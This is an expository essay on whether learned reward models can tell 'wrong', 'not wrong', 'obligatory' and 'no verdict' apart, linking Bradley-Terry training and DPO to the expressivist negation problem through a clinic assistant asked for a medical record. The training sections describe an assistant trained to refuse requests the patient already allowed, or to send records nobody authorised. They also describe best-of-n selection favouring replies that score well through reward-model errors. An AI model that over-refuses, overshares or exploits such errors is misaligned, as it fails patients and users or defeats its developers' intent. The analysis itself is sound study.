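# Representing prohibitions and their negations in learned reward models

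## Reward models and four verdicts on an action

A reward model is a neural network that scores or compares the responses of an AI system. Developers train it on judgements of such responses made by people or other AI systems. They then use its output to train a second model or to select among that model's responses. The second model is usually a chatbot or an assistant that can take actions for a user, and its behaviour depends in part on what the reward model can represent.

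Some of the judgements behind the training data are moral. An annotator may think that a response does something wrong, that it does nothing wrong, or that not doing it would be wrong, or may have reached no view. In English, descriptions of these four states differ by little more than the position of the word "not". One family of theories in moral philosophy has trouble distinguishing them, which philosophers call the negation problem. It is a separate question whether a network that reduces such judgements to a single number can distinguish them, and the answer affects which requests assistants refuse and how they act.

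### Training and using a reward model

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides this procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Then they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

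The preference data consist of prompts with pairs of responses. Suppose a clinic runs an assistant that can open patient files and send messages, and an employer asks for an employee's medical record. Response A sends the record. Response B declines and offers to ask the employee for consent. An annotator marks B as better. In the most common form of the data, the label records only that B is better, not how much better or why.

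Developers use comparisons because people find them easier than grades. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who doesn't know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. But according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators judge under time pressure and from within a culture, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Zhao also warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn little more than coarse habits of refusal or format. In the clinic's case, a dataset in which every rejected response sends a record without consent would contain no example of a record that the assistant could properly send.

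A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns one number. Developers usually build it by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that converts the model's final internal state into a score. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available language model. Training it for a single pass through the human preference pairs gave better results than training it for longer.

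To connect scores with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If B leads by 2 points the probability is about 0.88, and if B leads by 4 it is about 0.98. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. When the annotator chose B, a model that puts B ahead by 2 points has a loss of about 0.13, while a model that puts A ahead by 2 has a loss of about 2.13. Training lowers the loss by raising B's score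 relative to A's, most strongly where the model has the order wrong. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so no particular score marks the point at which responses become acceptable.

Zhao treats the formula as an approximation that does not require human values to be a single quantity. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreement about values.

A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is preferable, without scoring either one alone. Its output can therefore contain patterns that no set of scores could reproduce, such as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Because it cannot grade a single response, a developer with ten candidates has to run comparisons among them, whereas a scalar model would give each one a score.

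Developers can use a scalar reward model to select responses or to train a language model. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) did this in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, drawing up to 256 responses for each of 100 prompts. In reinforcement learning, developers score each completed response and use the score to update the language model. Both methods use the score in place of an annotator's judgment, on prompts that no annotator has seen.

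### Four verdicts on sharing a record

The label in the clinic example shows that the annotator preferred withholding the record to sharing it, but not which moral judgement, if any, motivated that preference. The table lists four verdicts on the employer's request, each with a situation it would fit.

| Verdict | Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing is wrong | The patient has refused consent. | Withhold the record. |
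| Not sharing is wrong | The patient needs the employer to have the record today, and the clinic has promised to send it. | Send the record. |
| Sharing is not wrong | The patient has agreed that the clinic may send the record. | Treat sharing as allowed, and let the clinic's instructions and the patient's interests settle whether to send it. |
| No verdict on sharing | The consent form is missing, and nobody knows whether the patient signed it. | Hold the record back for now and find out, or pass the question to someone who can decide. |

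The first and last rows can look the same from outside, because in both the record stays in the file for now. But a refusal of consent settles the question, while a missing form leaves the assistant with something to find out, and the right response changes as soon as the form is found.

The first three verdicts differ in where the word "not" stands. Negating the act in "it is wrong to share the record" gives "it is wrong not to share the record". This is inner negation, and it produces an obligation. Georg Henrik von Wright, the central early figure in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), set out the equivalence in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963): one ought to do what one must not leave undone. So "it is wrong not to share" and "the assistant should share" mean the same thing if "should" expresses an obligation and not just advice. Negating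 the verdict instead gives "it is not wrong to share the record". This is outer negation, which denies the prohibition but leaves open whether there is an obligation.

Logicians write these claims with one operator. Let O mean "it is obligatory that", let ¬ mean "not", and let p be the sentence "the assistant shares the record". Under the traditional definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the verdicts become:

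- Sharing is wrong: O¬p
- Not sharing is wrong: Op
- Sharing is not wrong: ¬O¬p
- Sharing is optional: ¬Op and ¬O¬p

The last line makes a narrower claim than the third, because "Sharing is not wrong" is true whether sharing is optional or obligatory.

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. "Sharing is wrong" and "sharing is not wrong" are an example, since the second denies the first. Two statements are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "the assistant should share the record" and "the assistant should not share the record." Suppose that the patient has agreed to the disclosure, the employer asked only as a matter of routine, and no promise or law requires the clinic to answer. The assistant would wrong nobody by sharing or by declining, so both statements are false. Showing that one of them is false therefore does not establish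 that the other is true.

Everyday English blurs the difference between having no obligation to act and having an obligation not to act. A manager who says "I don't think the assistant should share that" usually means that the assistant should withhold it, although the sentence literally means only that the assistant has no obligation to share it.

The other half of the definition, that the two statements cannot both be true, assumes that obligations never conflict, which philosophers dispute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone promises one friend to meet Jones and promises another friend not to, and seems to incur both obligations. Similarly, a clinic might promise the employer that it will share the record and promise the patient that it won't. Someone who accepts such conflicts would say that "should share" and "should not share" can both be true and so are not strictly contraries.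 This does not affect the case of the consenting patient, where both statements are false whether or not obligations can conflict elsewhere.

"Optional" also does not mean "indifferent", although writers on the subject have often used the words interchangeably. Returning a borrowed car may be a duty, while buying its owner dinner as well is optional but still good. Similarly, an assistant may have two permissible responses to the employer, one clearly better than the other.

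Standard deontic logic classifies every act as obligatory, optional or forbidden, so it has no place for "no verdict", where an act's status is unsettled. Such cases occur in law. For example, before any legislature addressed the matter, it may have been legally undecided whether a website could store its users' search data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one repair, which adds an operator meaning "according to this body of rules". It can then be true according to the rules that an act has one of the three statuses, even if the rules don't settle which one.

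The same device works for a person's judgments. "The annotator has judged that sharing is not wrong" states a conclusion the annotator reached, whereas "The annotator has not judged that sharing is wrong" states only that the annotator did not reach a particular conclusion, which is also true of an annotator who has not thought about the matter. An annotator with no verdict has judged sharing neither wrong nor not wrong. This negation applies to the judging and implies nothing about whether sharing is wrong.

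Rules and authorities produce a similar pair, which von Wright called strong and weak permission. An act has weak permission if no norm forbids it, and strong permission if, roughly, the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. He argued that the two differ because nobody can list all possible acts in advance; people could not get drunk before someone discovered how to distil alcohol, and lawgivers had to take a position afterwards. A clinic that wrote its privacy policy before it had an assistant may likewise have no rule about automated replies to employers. Sending the record would then break no rule of the clinic, though nobody there has permitted it. The clinic could declare that it permits whatever its rules do not forbid, but on von Wright's account that declaration is itself a permission, which the authority may or may not have issued. The legal philosophers Carlos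 Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made a related distinction between a norm, which prescribes or permits something, and a norm-proposition, which reports what an authority has prescribed or permitted. Åqvist's *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions* (2008) supplied formal systems for this distinction. "Employers may have the record" grants a permission when the clinic's director adopts it as policy. When a receptionist repeats it, the sentence is a report, and a listener may need to ask whether the director allowed the disclosure or merely never prohibited it.

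### Consequences for training

Von Wright and the logicians wrote about human authorities and legal codes, so applying their work to reward models is an inference. Two failures seem likely. A reward model that scores undecided cases as forbidden, or treats "the assistant need not share" as "the assistant must not share", would train an assistant to refuse requests the patient has already agreed to. If it instead scores the absence of a prohibition as a permission, it would train the assistant to send records that nobody has authorised it to send.

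Choosing responses by score can make such errors more harmful. Go and colleagues used one reward model to define the correct preferences, trained other models on its labels, and then picked responses by the new models' scores. As the number of candidates grew, those scores drifted further from the scores of the model that had defined the preferences. An assistant that chooses among hundreds of candidate replies to the employer has more chances to find one that scores well only because the reward model treats silence as permission.

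## The negation problem in moral philosophy

Expressivism is the view that a moral sentence expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. According to expressivists, someone who sincerely says "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing. Their opponents, the cognitivists, think the sentence expresses a belief, which can be true or false like the belief that grass is green. Expressivists argue that their view explains why people tend to avoid acts they judge wrong, since disapproval motivates people, and that it doesn't require them to say what moral facts are.

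Expressivists have to explain the logic of moral sentences without starting from truth. "Stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" are inconsistent. A cognitivist can explain this by saying that the two cannot both be true, but an expressivist has to find a conflict between the attitudes the sentences express. This is the negation problem, one of a family of difficulties that Woods surveys in *The Frege-Geach Problem*. The family also includes Peter Geach's argument about conditionals.

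A reward model also ranks responses without stating anything about them. The expressivists' attempts to recover "not wrong" from attitudes therefore give some idea of how much structure a ranking needs to represent that verdict.

### Three places for "not"

Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, raised the difficulty against the expressivist Simon Blackburn. He argued that accepting the negation of a moral sentence is easily confused with merely refusing to accept the sentence. Schroeder (2008), in *how expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, sets out the argument with a thinker called Jon. With stealing as the example, it runs as follows:

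| What Jon thinks | The same thing as an attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of stealing. |
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of stealing. |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not stealing. |

In the left column, "not" can negate "thinks", "wrong" or "stealing". In the right column, it can negate only "disapproves" or "stealing", because "disapproves" combines "thinks" and "wrong" in a single verb. The right column therefore has no entry for the outer negation, the verdict that an act is not wrong.

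Neither of the available phrases means "Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong." "Jon does not disapprove of stealing" is also true if Jon has never thought about stealing. "Jon disapproves of not stealing" means that he thinks people are obliged to steal. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, point out that the three negations differ in strength. If Jon is consistent and thinks that not stealing is wrong, he also thinks that stealing is not wrong, and if he thinks that, he does not think that stealing is wrong, but neither inference holds in reverse.

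Schroeder proves that "stealing is not wrong" cannot express disapproval of some other act. Suppose it expressed disapproval of an act x. For disapproving of x to conflict with disapproving of stealing in the way that contradictory beliefs conflict, x and stealing must be incompatible, so that nobody can do both. By the same reasoning, "not stealing is not wrong" must express disapproval of some act y that is incompatible with not stealing. Then x and y are incompatible, because doing x requires not stealing and doing y requires stealing. So "stealing is not wrong" and "not stealing is not wrong" should be inconsistent too. But they are consistent, and together they mean that stealing is optional. Few people believe that of stealing, but people ordinarily believe it of sharing a medical record when the patient has agreed and nobody is owed an answer.

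### Tolerance and two kinds of inconsistency

The obvious remedy is to say that "stealing is not wrong" expresses another attitude, tolerance of stealing. Schroeder agrees that this fills the gap in the table, but he objects that nobody has explained why it is inconsistent to tolerate and disapprove of the same act. He compares this remedy to a speaker who believes in two unrelated properties, permissibility and impermissibility, declares that nothing can have both, and announces that by "not permissible" she means "impermissible". Her words would follow the right rules, but she would have assumed the incompatibility that the meaning of "not" ought to explain.

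To make the complaint precise, Schroeder distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency between states of mind:

- **A-type inconsistency** arises when someone holds the same attitude towards inconsistent contents. Believing that the shop is open and believing that it is not open is an example, as is intending to go and intending not to go.
- **B-type inconsistency** arises between two different attitudes towards the same content. Disapproving of stealing and tolerating stealing would be an example.

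Some attitudes do not produce A-type inconsistency. A person can wonder whether the shop is open and also wonder whether it is not open without making a mistake. Schroeder calls an attitude "inconsistency-transmitting" if holding it towards inconsistent contents is itself inconsistent, as with belief and intention. Since intention has this property without being a belief, he allows expressivists to assume that disapproval has it too. But he does not allow them to assume B-type inconsistency, because he finds few good examples of it.

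The number of unexplained conflicts also grows quickly. Someone may think stealing is wrong and lying is wrong, which differs from thinking that doing both together is wrong. The conjunction therefore seems to need an attitude of its own, its negation needs another, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this consequence and assign a new kind of attitude to every new logical construction. Schroeder thinks they have listed what expressivists need to explain without explaining it.

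Other philosophers think Schroeder asks too much. Woods observes that approving and disapproving of the same act clearly conflict, although a person can approve of two incompatible acts without conflict. The conflict between approval and disapproval looks like an ordinary B-type inconsistency. Woods concludes that Schroeder has given his opponents more to explain but has not shown that they cannot explain it. That seems right, and any proposed answer still faces two tests. It should distinguish the lines of the table, and it should derive the conflict between "wrong" and "not wrong" from something simpler.

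### Plans, blame and rejection

Allan Gibbard answers the negation problem by imagining a planner who has decided what to do in every conceivable situation. He calls such a complete plan a hyperplan. Each moral sentence is compatible with some hyperplans and rules out the others. "Stealing is wrong" is compatible with the hyperplans that reject stealing, and "stealing is not wrong" is compatible with all the rest. No hyperplan belongs to both sets, so nobody can consistently accept both sentences. Gibbard also pairs each hyperplan with a possible state of the world, which lets him treat sentences that mix moral and factual claims.

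Schroeder objects that the sets of plans only describe the state of mind that expressivists need. Assigning the remaining plans to "stealing is not wrong" stipulates that the sentence expresses some state that conflicts with disapproval, without identifying the state or explaining the conflict. He adds that Gibbard's planners always decide for or against an act. If so, every plan that does not reject stealing requires it, and "not wrong" means the same as "obligatory". *Norms and Negation* (Unwin 2001) also raises a problem for Gibbard's logic.

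Silk (2015), in *How to Be an Ethical Expressivist*, rejects that reading of Gibbard. He points to passages where a hyperplan merely permits an act because contrary acts tie for best. His own objections concern people unlike the ideal planner. Real people are often undecided, and Gibbard does not explain what makes a person's state of mind indecision rather than indifference. Even someone with a settled mind may decide to take no position on an act. That person disagrees with requiring the act but does not thereby permit omitting it.

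Schroeder's solution is to divide disapproval into two parts. He posits a general positive attitude, "being for", and proposes that to disapprove of stealing is to be for blaming people for stealing. The extra verb supplies the missing place for "not":

| What Jon thinks | Schroeder's analysis |
|---|---|
| Stealing is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for stealing. |
| (He does not think that stealing is wrong.) | Jon is not for blaming for stealing. |
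| Stealing is not wrong. | Jon is for not blaming for stealing. |
| Not stealing is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for not stealing. |

The conflict between "wrong" and "not wrong" is now A-type, because Jon would be for two incompatible things, blaming and not blaming. The earlier proof no longer applies either, because a person can refrain from blaming those who steal and also refrain from blaming those who do not, so stealing can be optional. Schroeder extends the idea to longer sentences with a single rule: if a moral sentence expresses being for something, its negation expresses being for the negation of that thing.

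Sinclair (2011), in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation*, replies that this analysis does not preserve the meaning of "stealing is wrong" inside "it is not the case that stealing is wrong". The first sentence expresses being for blaming for stealing, and the second expresses being for not blaming for stealing. The second attitude does not contain the first; they share only the idea of blaming for stealing. Sinclair also objects to building blame into the meaning of "wrong". Some utilitarians, such as J. J. C. Smart, hold that an act can be wrong even when blaming the person who did it would be a mistake, and this view does not seem self-contradictory, though it may be false.

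Sinclair offers two alternatives to Schroeder's account. In the first, thinking stealing wrong is a policy of avoiding it and discouraging it in others, and thinking it not wrong is rejecting that policy. Whoever rejects the policy is committed to some other response to stealing, without having settled which. That differs from having no opinion, and also from the agnostic's position that nobody could have sufficient reason to decide either way. Sinclair argues that the two attitudes conflict because people use moral attitudes to guide and coordinate action, and recommending a policy while also recommending some other response in its place defeats that purpose. In the second, calling stealing wrong signals an intention to defend disapproval of stealing in discussion, and calling it not wrong signals an intention to attack that disapproval. Nobody can consistently intend both. Sinclair claims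 to have shown that Schroeder's is not the only way to make room for the missing "not", but does not claim to have a complete logic of attitudes.

Schroeder's analysis also has trouble with factual sentences. "Stealing is wrong or stealing is fun" joins a moral claim to a factual one, so he needs a single attitude that covers both. He therefore treats believing that grass is green as being for proceeding as if grass is green. Incurvati and Schlöder explain in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* that this creates one place too many for "not". Being for not proceeding as if grass is green is weaker than being for proceeding as if it is not green, and only the stronger attitude matches "grass is not green". Schroeder's repair assigns each sentence a stronger and a weaker attitude, which coincide when the sentence is moral. But "stealing might be wrong" then expresses the same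 attitude as "stealing is wrong" under the treatment of "might" that he suggests. Schroeder acknowledges that something has to be revised. Without a revision, an annotator who only suspects that a response is wrong would count as having condemned it.

Incurvati and Schlöder begin with two attitudes, assent and dissent. A person who asks "Is stealing wrong?" and answers "Yes" expresses assent, and one who answers "No" expresses dissent. They take it as basic that assenting to a proposition conflicts with dissenting from it. They then explain "wrong" by the inferences people may draw with it. Assenting to "stealing is wrong" commits a person to disapproving of stealing, and vice versa. Because "wrong" remains an ordinary predicate, "not" can attach to it as it attaches to "green".

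A person can dissent from a claim without assenting to its negation. In an example from Incurvati and Schlöder, Alice says that X or Y will win an election, and Bob answers, "No! X or Y or Z will win." Bob dissents from Alice's claim without asserting that X and Y will both lose. If he later learns that Z has dropped out, he can accept her claim without having changed his mind. Incurvati and Schlöder call such dissent unstable. Saying that stealing might not be wrong expresses unstable dissent from "stealing is wrong", while saying that it is not wrong expresses stable dissent, which new information alone cannot undo.

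The conflict between assent and dissent is B-type, and Schroeder would ask for an explanation of it. Incurvati and Schlöder reply that he also doesn't explain why some attitudes transmit inconsistency and others, such as wondering, do not. They argue that every theory has to take some conflict as basic, and that anyone can observe theirs in how people answer questions. This seems a fair answer to the charge of stipulation. However, their account requires people who can assent to and dissent from sentences containing "wrong", so it is less useful to someone who starts with only a ranking.

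### Deriving verdicts from preferences

Jamie Dreier starts with a preference ranking. Preferences guide choice and, on the usual view, are not beliefs about what is better. They also have a logic, since some combinations of preferences are incoherent. Dreier amends Gibbard's account so that a planner can be indifferent between several top-ranked options, each of which is then permissible but not obligatory. This requires him to distinguish indifference from indecision, which he tries to do using strict preference alone.

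He defines a person as indifferent between two options if she prefers neither to the other, prefers the same other options to each, and ranks the same other options below each. If she prefers neither but at least one of the other two conditions fails, she is undecided. For example, she might have no preference between a doughnut and either ten or eleven jellybeans, but prefer eleven jellybeans to ten. She is then undecided between the doughnut and ten jellybeans, because she prefers eleven jellybeans to ten but not to the doughnut.

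Silk's counterexample concerns Chip, who prefers both chocolate and vanilla ice cream to being stabbed, and prefers winning the lottery to either. He has never considered how the two flavours compare. He ranks both the same way against everything else he has compared them with, so he is indifferent between them by Dreier's definition, though in fact he is undecided. Dreier anticipated such cases and replied that they become rare once a person also has preferences among gambles, which give many more options to compare. Silk answers that asking Chip to choose among such gambles may lead him to form the preference he lacked, which would remove the indecision the questions were supposed to detect.

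Silk keeps Dreier's strategy but begins with weak preference, written u ≽ v, which means that u is at least as preferred as v. The relation is reflexive (u ≽ u always holds) and transitive (u ≽ v and v ≽ w together imply u ≽ w). It may have gaps, meaning that for some pairs neither u ≽ v nor v ≽ u holds. An option u is strictly preferred to v if u ≽ v holds and v ≽ u does not.

The items in the ordering are possibilities, or complete ways that things might go. The best possibilities are those to which no other is strictly preferred, and Silk assumes for simplicity that there are some. His definitions are then:

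| Status | Definition |
|---|---|
| An act is required | It occurs in all the best possibilities. |
| An act is forbidden | It occurs in none of the best possibilities. |
| An act is merely permitted | It occurs in some of the best possibilities but not all. |
| u and v are indifferent | u ≽ v and v ≽ u |
| u and v are incomparable | Neither u ≽ v nor v ≽ u |

Suppose only two possibilities matter for the clinic's assistant, one in which it sends the record and one in which it declines. If the patient has refused consent, declining ranks higher, so it is the single best possibility and sending is forbidden. If the clinic has promised the record and the patient needs it delivered, sending ranks higher and is required. If the patient has agreed and nothing else depends on the choice, the two may tie. Both are then best, and sending is permitted but not required.

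These definitions also provide the third place for "not". An act is required if it occurs in all the best possibilities, not required if it is missing from at least one, and forbidden if it is missing from all of them. Explaining why "required" and "not required" conflict no longer takes a special attitude of tolerance, because no ordering can have an act in all of its best possibilities and also lack it in some. Schwartz and Hom likewise trace the difficulty to a hidden "all". They suggest that, on one reading, to love tennis is to like it in all ways, so a person may fail to love tennis while liking it in some ways. They conclude that the negation problem comes from words such as "required" and "permitted", not from expressivism.

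Silk relies on decision theorists to explain why incoherent preferences are a fault, and claims only to have reduced the expressivist's problem to theirs. He also acknowledges that some philosophers separate words of evaluation, such as "good", from words of obligation, such as "must", and may accept that only the evaluative words express preferences. This distinction matters for training data because an annotator can prefer a polite refusal to a curt one without thinking the curt one wrong.

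A single ordering still cannot represent a person who has reached no verdict, so Silk uses a set of orderings, one for each way the person could coherently make up her mind. She believes that an act is required if it is required in every ordering in the set, and she lacks that belief if it is not required in at least one. She believes that omitting the act is permitted only if the omission is permitted in every ordering. The last two conditions separate lacking the belief that an act is required from believing that it is not required, a distinction Unwin had accused expressivists of losing.

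Sometimes an annotator is undecided because she lacks a fact. The annotator who cannot find the consent form may know exactly how to rank the options if the patient signed and how to rank them if the patient refused. Silk can represent her uncertainty by pairing each ordering of the options with a possible state of the world. In some pairs the patient signed and sending is permitted, while in others the patient refused and sending is forbidden, so she has no verdict.

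### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability can produce the same verdict on an act. If no option is better than either sending or declining, each is permitted but not required, whether the two are tied or cannot be compared. A small improvement to one of them can distinguish these cases, because it would break a tie but may leave the two incomparable.

Silk gives the example of a parent who can save only one of two children, A or B. The parent treats each life as uniquely precious and prefers neither outcome. Someone then offers the parent a box of tissues for saving A. The parent would rather save A with the tissues than without them, but still does not prefer saving A with the tissues to saving B. Philosophers call such an attitude insensitive to mild sweetening.

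If saving A and saving B were tied, anything strictly preferred to saving A would also be strictly preferred to saving B, by transitivity. Saving A with the tissues would then be the only best option, so saving A would be required. When the two are incomparable, saving A with the tissues is strictly preferred to saving A alone but not to saving B, so saving either child remains permitted.

The test does not separate incomparability from indecision. The person choosing between the doughnut and the jellybeans is undecided, and one more jellybean does not settle her choice either. The parent in Silk's example has thought the matter through, and further reflection would not change the parent's attitude. Silk distinguishes the two cases by what people do when they have to choose. An undecided person puts off the choice, while someone who has settled on incomparability is willing to take either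 option.

Choices can also reveal incomparability without an improvement to either option. In Silk's example, Alice is buying one of three beers. From best to worst, she ranks them x, y, z for taste and y, z, x for smell. When only x and z are left, she might pick either, which looks like indifference. But if y is available, she never takes z, because y beats it on both counts, whereas she might still take x. If she were indifferent between x and z, they would be interchangeable in every choice. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat options as incomparable, and Silk does not settle the question. He argues that people can have this attitude even if no values are truly incomparable, so expressivists should be able to describe it. Researchers can run a similar test on a trained model by improving one of two closely matched responses.

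### How far a reward model resembles an attitude

None of these philosophers discusses reward models, so the comparison is an inference from their work. A scalar reward model matches Silk's weak preference in one respect, because it ranks responses without asserting anything. For a given prompt, response A ranks at or above response B if r(A) ≥ r(B). This relation is reflexive and transitive, as his definitions require, and ranking A above B is not true or false in the way that the claim that the patient signed the form is. Developers also use the ranking to shape what an assistant does, much as a person's preferences guide her choices.

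The resemblance is limited because a scalar reward model cannot represent two responses as incomparable. Either one score is higher or the two are equal, and if they are equal, any increase in one breaks the tie. The model also supplies only one ordering, so it has no counterpart to the undecided person whose possible orderings disagree.

Exact ties between scores are also likely to be rare, so if Silk's definitions are applied directly to a set of scored responses, there will usually be a single best response, and whatever it does will count as required. The category "merely permitted" then almost disappears, as it does in Schroeder's reading of Gibbard. The result also depends on which responses are in the set. If every candidate sends the record without consent, doing so counts as required. Silk's ordering, by contrast, covers all the relevant possibilities, including those in which the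 assistant declines.

A person whose preferences are incoherent has a reason to revise them, and Dreier and Silk use this to explain why "wrong" and "not wrong" conflict. By contrast, a scalar reward model always ranks the responses to a single prompt coherently, whatever the annotators thought, because it gives each response a single number. A pairwise preference model can produce circular preferences, but these are a fault only by a standard that its developers apply. Neither kind of model has separate outputs for assent and dissent, so a low score does not show whether the annotators rejected a response or merely preferred another.

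Expressivists must also explain what "not wrong" means for speakers who already use the phrase correctly. Developers have no such task, because a bare score is not a sentence and has no meaning of that kind. The negation problem therefore does not prove that reward models must confuse the four verdicts. Developers face a practical difficulty, because an annotator may have clearly distinguished "not wrong" from "no verdict", and the distinction can still be lost when the judgement is converted to a label and the label to a score.

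## What comparisons between responses can teach

Most reward models learn from annotators' comparisons between responses. Whether a model can learn that an act is "not wrong" therefore depends on what those comparisons determine about its scores. For scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, much of this can be worked out with simple algebra. Pairwise preference models can learn more, but they too lack some of the distinctions between the four verdicts.

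### No fixed zero

Suppose the patient has refused consent, and the clinic's assistant could answer the employer in three ways. The table gives a reward model's score for each answer, before and after subtracting 3.

| Response | Score | Score minus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A: declines and explains why | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B: declines curtly | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| C: sends the record | −1.0 | −4.0 |

In both columns A leads B by 1.5, B leads C by 1.5, and A leads C by 3. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are therefore the same in both columns, about 0.82 for each gap of 1.5 and 0.95 for the gap of 3. If responses scoring above zero are acceptable and those below are not, the first column has two acceptable responses and the second has none, but comparisons between these responses cannot provide evidence for one column over the other.

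The same holds for any shift. Let x be the prompt, let r(x, y) be the score of response y, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The shift cancels, so it changes neither the preference probabilities nor the training loss. Zhao proves this and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. The overall level of a trained network's outputs comes from its starting point and from how it generalises, not from the labels.

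Because c(x) can differ between prompts, comparisons within a prompt also don't determine how a reply to the employer ranks against a reply to someone else. Annotators could compare responses to different prompts instead. For example, an annotator might prefer sending a record with the patient's consent to sending one without it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. If enough of these comparisons linked all the prompts, every prompt would have to share the same shift. But adding 3 to every score would still leave the differences unchanged, so the zero would remain arbitrary.

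Developers often choose a zero by convention. Go and colleagues describe it as standard practice to shift the scores so that they average zero over the training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over responses from the original language model, to keep the scale consistent during training. The three scores in the table average 0.5, so centring them gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The curt refusal gets zero because its score equals the average of the three, not because it is barely acceptable. If all three responses had disclosed the record, centring would still have put at least one of them at or above zero.

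The missing zero makes no difference to a developer who only wants to choose between responses. Best-of-n sampling picks the same response after any shift. In reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives the ideal solution to this problem:

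π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the original model's probability of the response, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β), so the factor cancels. If the original model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 1, the trained model gives them 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, whichever column of the table the scores come from. In practice a shift can still make training less stable, which is one reason developers centre the scores.

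Training on comparisons between responses favours the best response available, even if none is acceptable. A developer who wants the assistant to hold back when every candidate is wrong needs another source for the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses, such as labels on individual responses.

### A ranking without gaps

The scores in the table also don't distinguish a moral difference from a difference in courtesy. A and B differ in courtesy, while B and C differ in whether the assistant violates the patient's refusal, but both gaps are 1.5. The loss treats a preference for good manners the same way as a preference for keeping a confidence. The boundary between permissible and wrong responses could fall in either gap or in neither.

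Silk's definitions derive "required", "forbidden" and "merely permitted" from a ranking. They depend only on which possibilities are best, so they don't need a zero. They give the right result for these three responses. A is the single best response and doesn't send the record, so sending it is forbidden.

The result is worse when the patient has agreed and the assistant owes nobody an answer. Suppose a polite reply that sends the record scores 1.31 and a polite refusal scores 1.30. Silk's ordering could leave the two replies unranked, but a scalar model has to rank them, so by his definitions the assistant is required to send the record because of a difference of 0.01.

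How much such a difference affects the assistant depends on how developers use the score. Best-of-n sampling always picks the response that scores 1.31. Under the formula above, with β at 0.1, training raises the model's odds of sending the record by only about 10%, so it still gives both responses. This is close to the behaviour that permission would call for. With β at 0.001, the odds would rise more than twenty-thousandfold. Whether the assistant treats sending as optional therefore depends on β, a training setting that developers choose for other reasons.

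A developer could instead permit every response within some margin of the top score. A margin of 0.5 would cover both replies and restore a category between required and forbidden. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.62, so the rule would permit a response if annotators choose the best response over it no more than 62% of the time. This measures how often a response loses, not whether anyone condemns it. In the case of the patient who refused consent, the rule would forbid the curt refusal, which loses to A 82% of the time. A fluent reply with a subtle breach of privacy might lose only 55% of the time and be permitted.

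The margin also doesn't give a ranking with the properties that Silk assumes, which include transitive ties. If three responses score 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the one at 1.4 ties with each of the others, but those two don't tie with each other.

### Reversing the score

Multiplying every score by −1 to express "not" reverses the ranking. The scores 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 become −2.0, −0.5 and 1.0, so sending the record against the patient's wishes becomes the best response. Under Silk's definitions, an act that was forbidden is now required. The change has turned "sharing is wrong" into "not sharing is wrong" instead of the intended "sharing is not wrong".

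The difference is easiest to see with only two responses, one that sends the record and one that declines:

| Claim | Condition on the scores |
|---|---|
| Sending is wrong. | r(send) < r(decline) |
| Sending is not wrong. | r(send) ≥ r(decline) |
| Result of reversing the first line | r(send) > r(decline) |

If "wrong" means that declining scores higher than sending, "not wrong" means only that it doesn't, so the two can tie. Reversing the score would rule out that tie. "Not wrong" therefore covers every ranking in which declining doesn't score higher than sending, much as Gibbard assigned the sentence to all the plans that do not reject the act. Any single score that fits this description is more specific than the verdict, because it makes sending either required or optional, when the annotator may have judged only that it isn't wrong.

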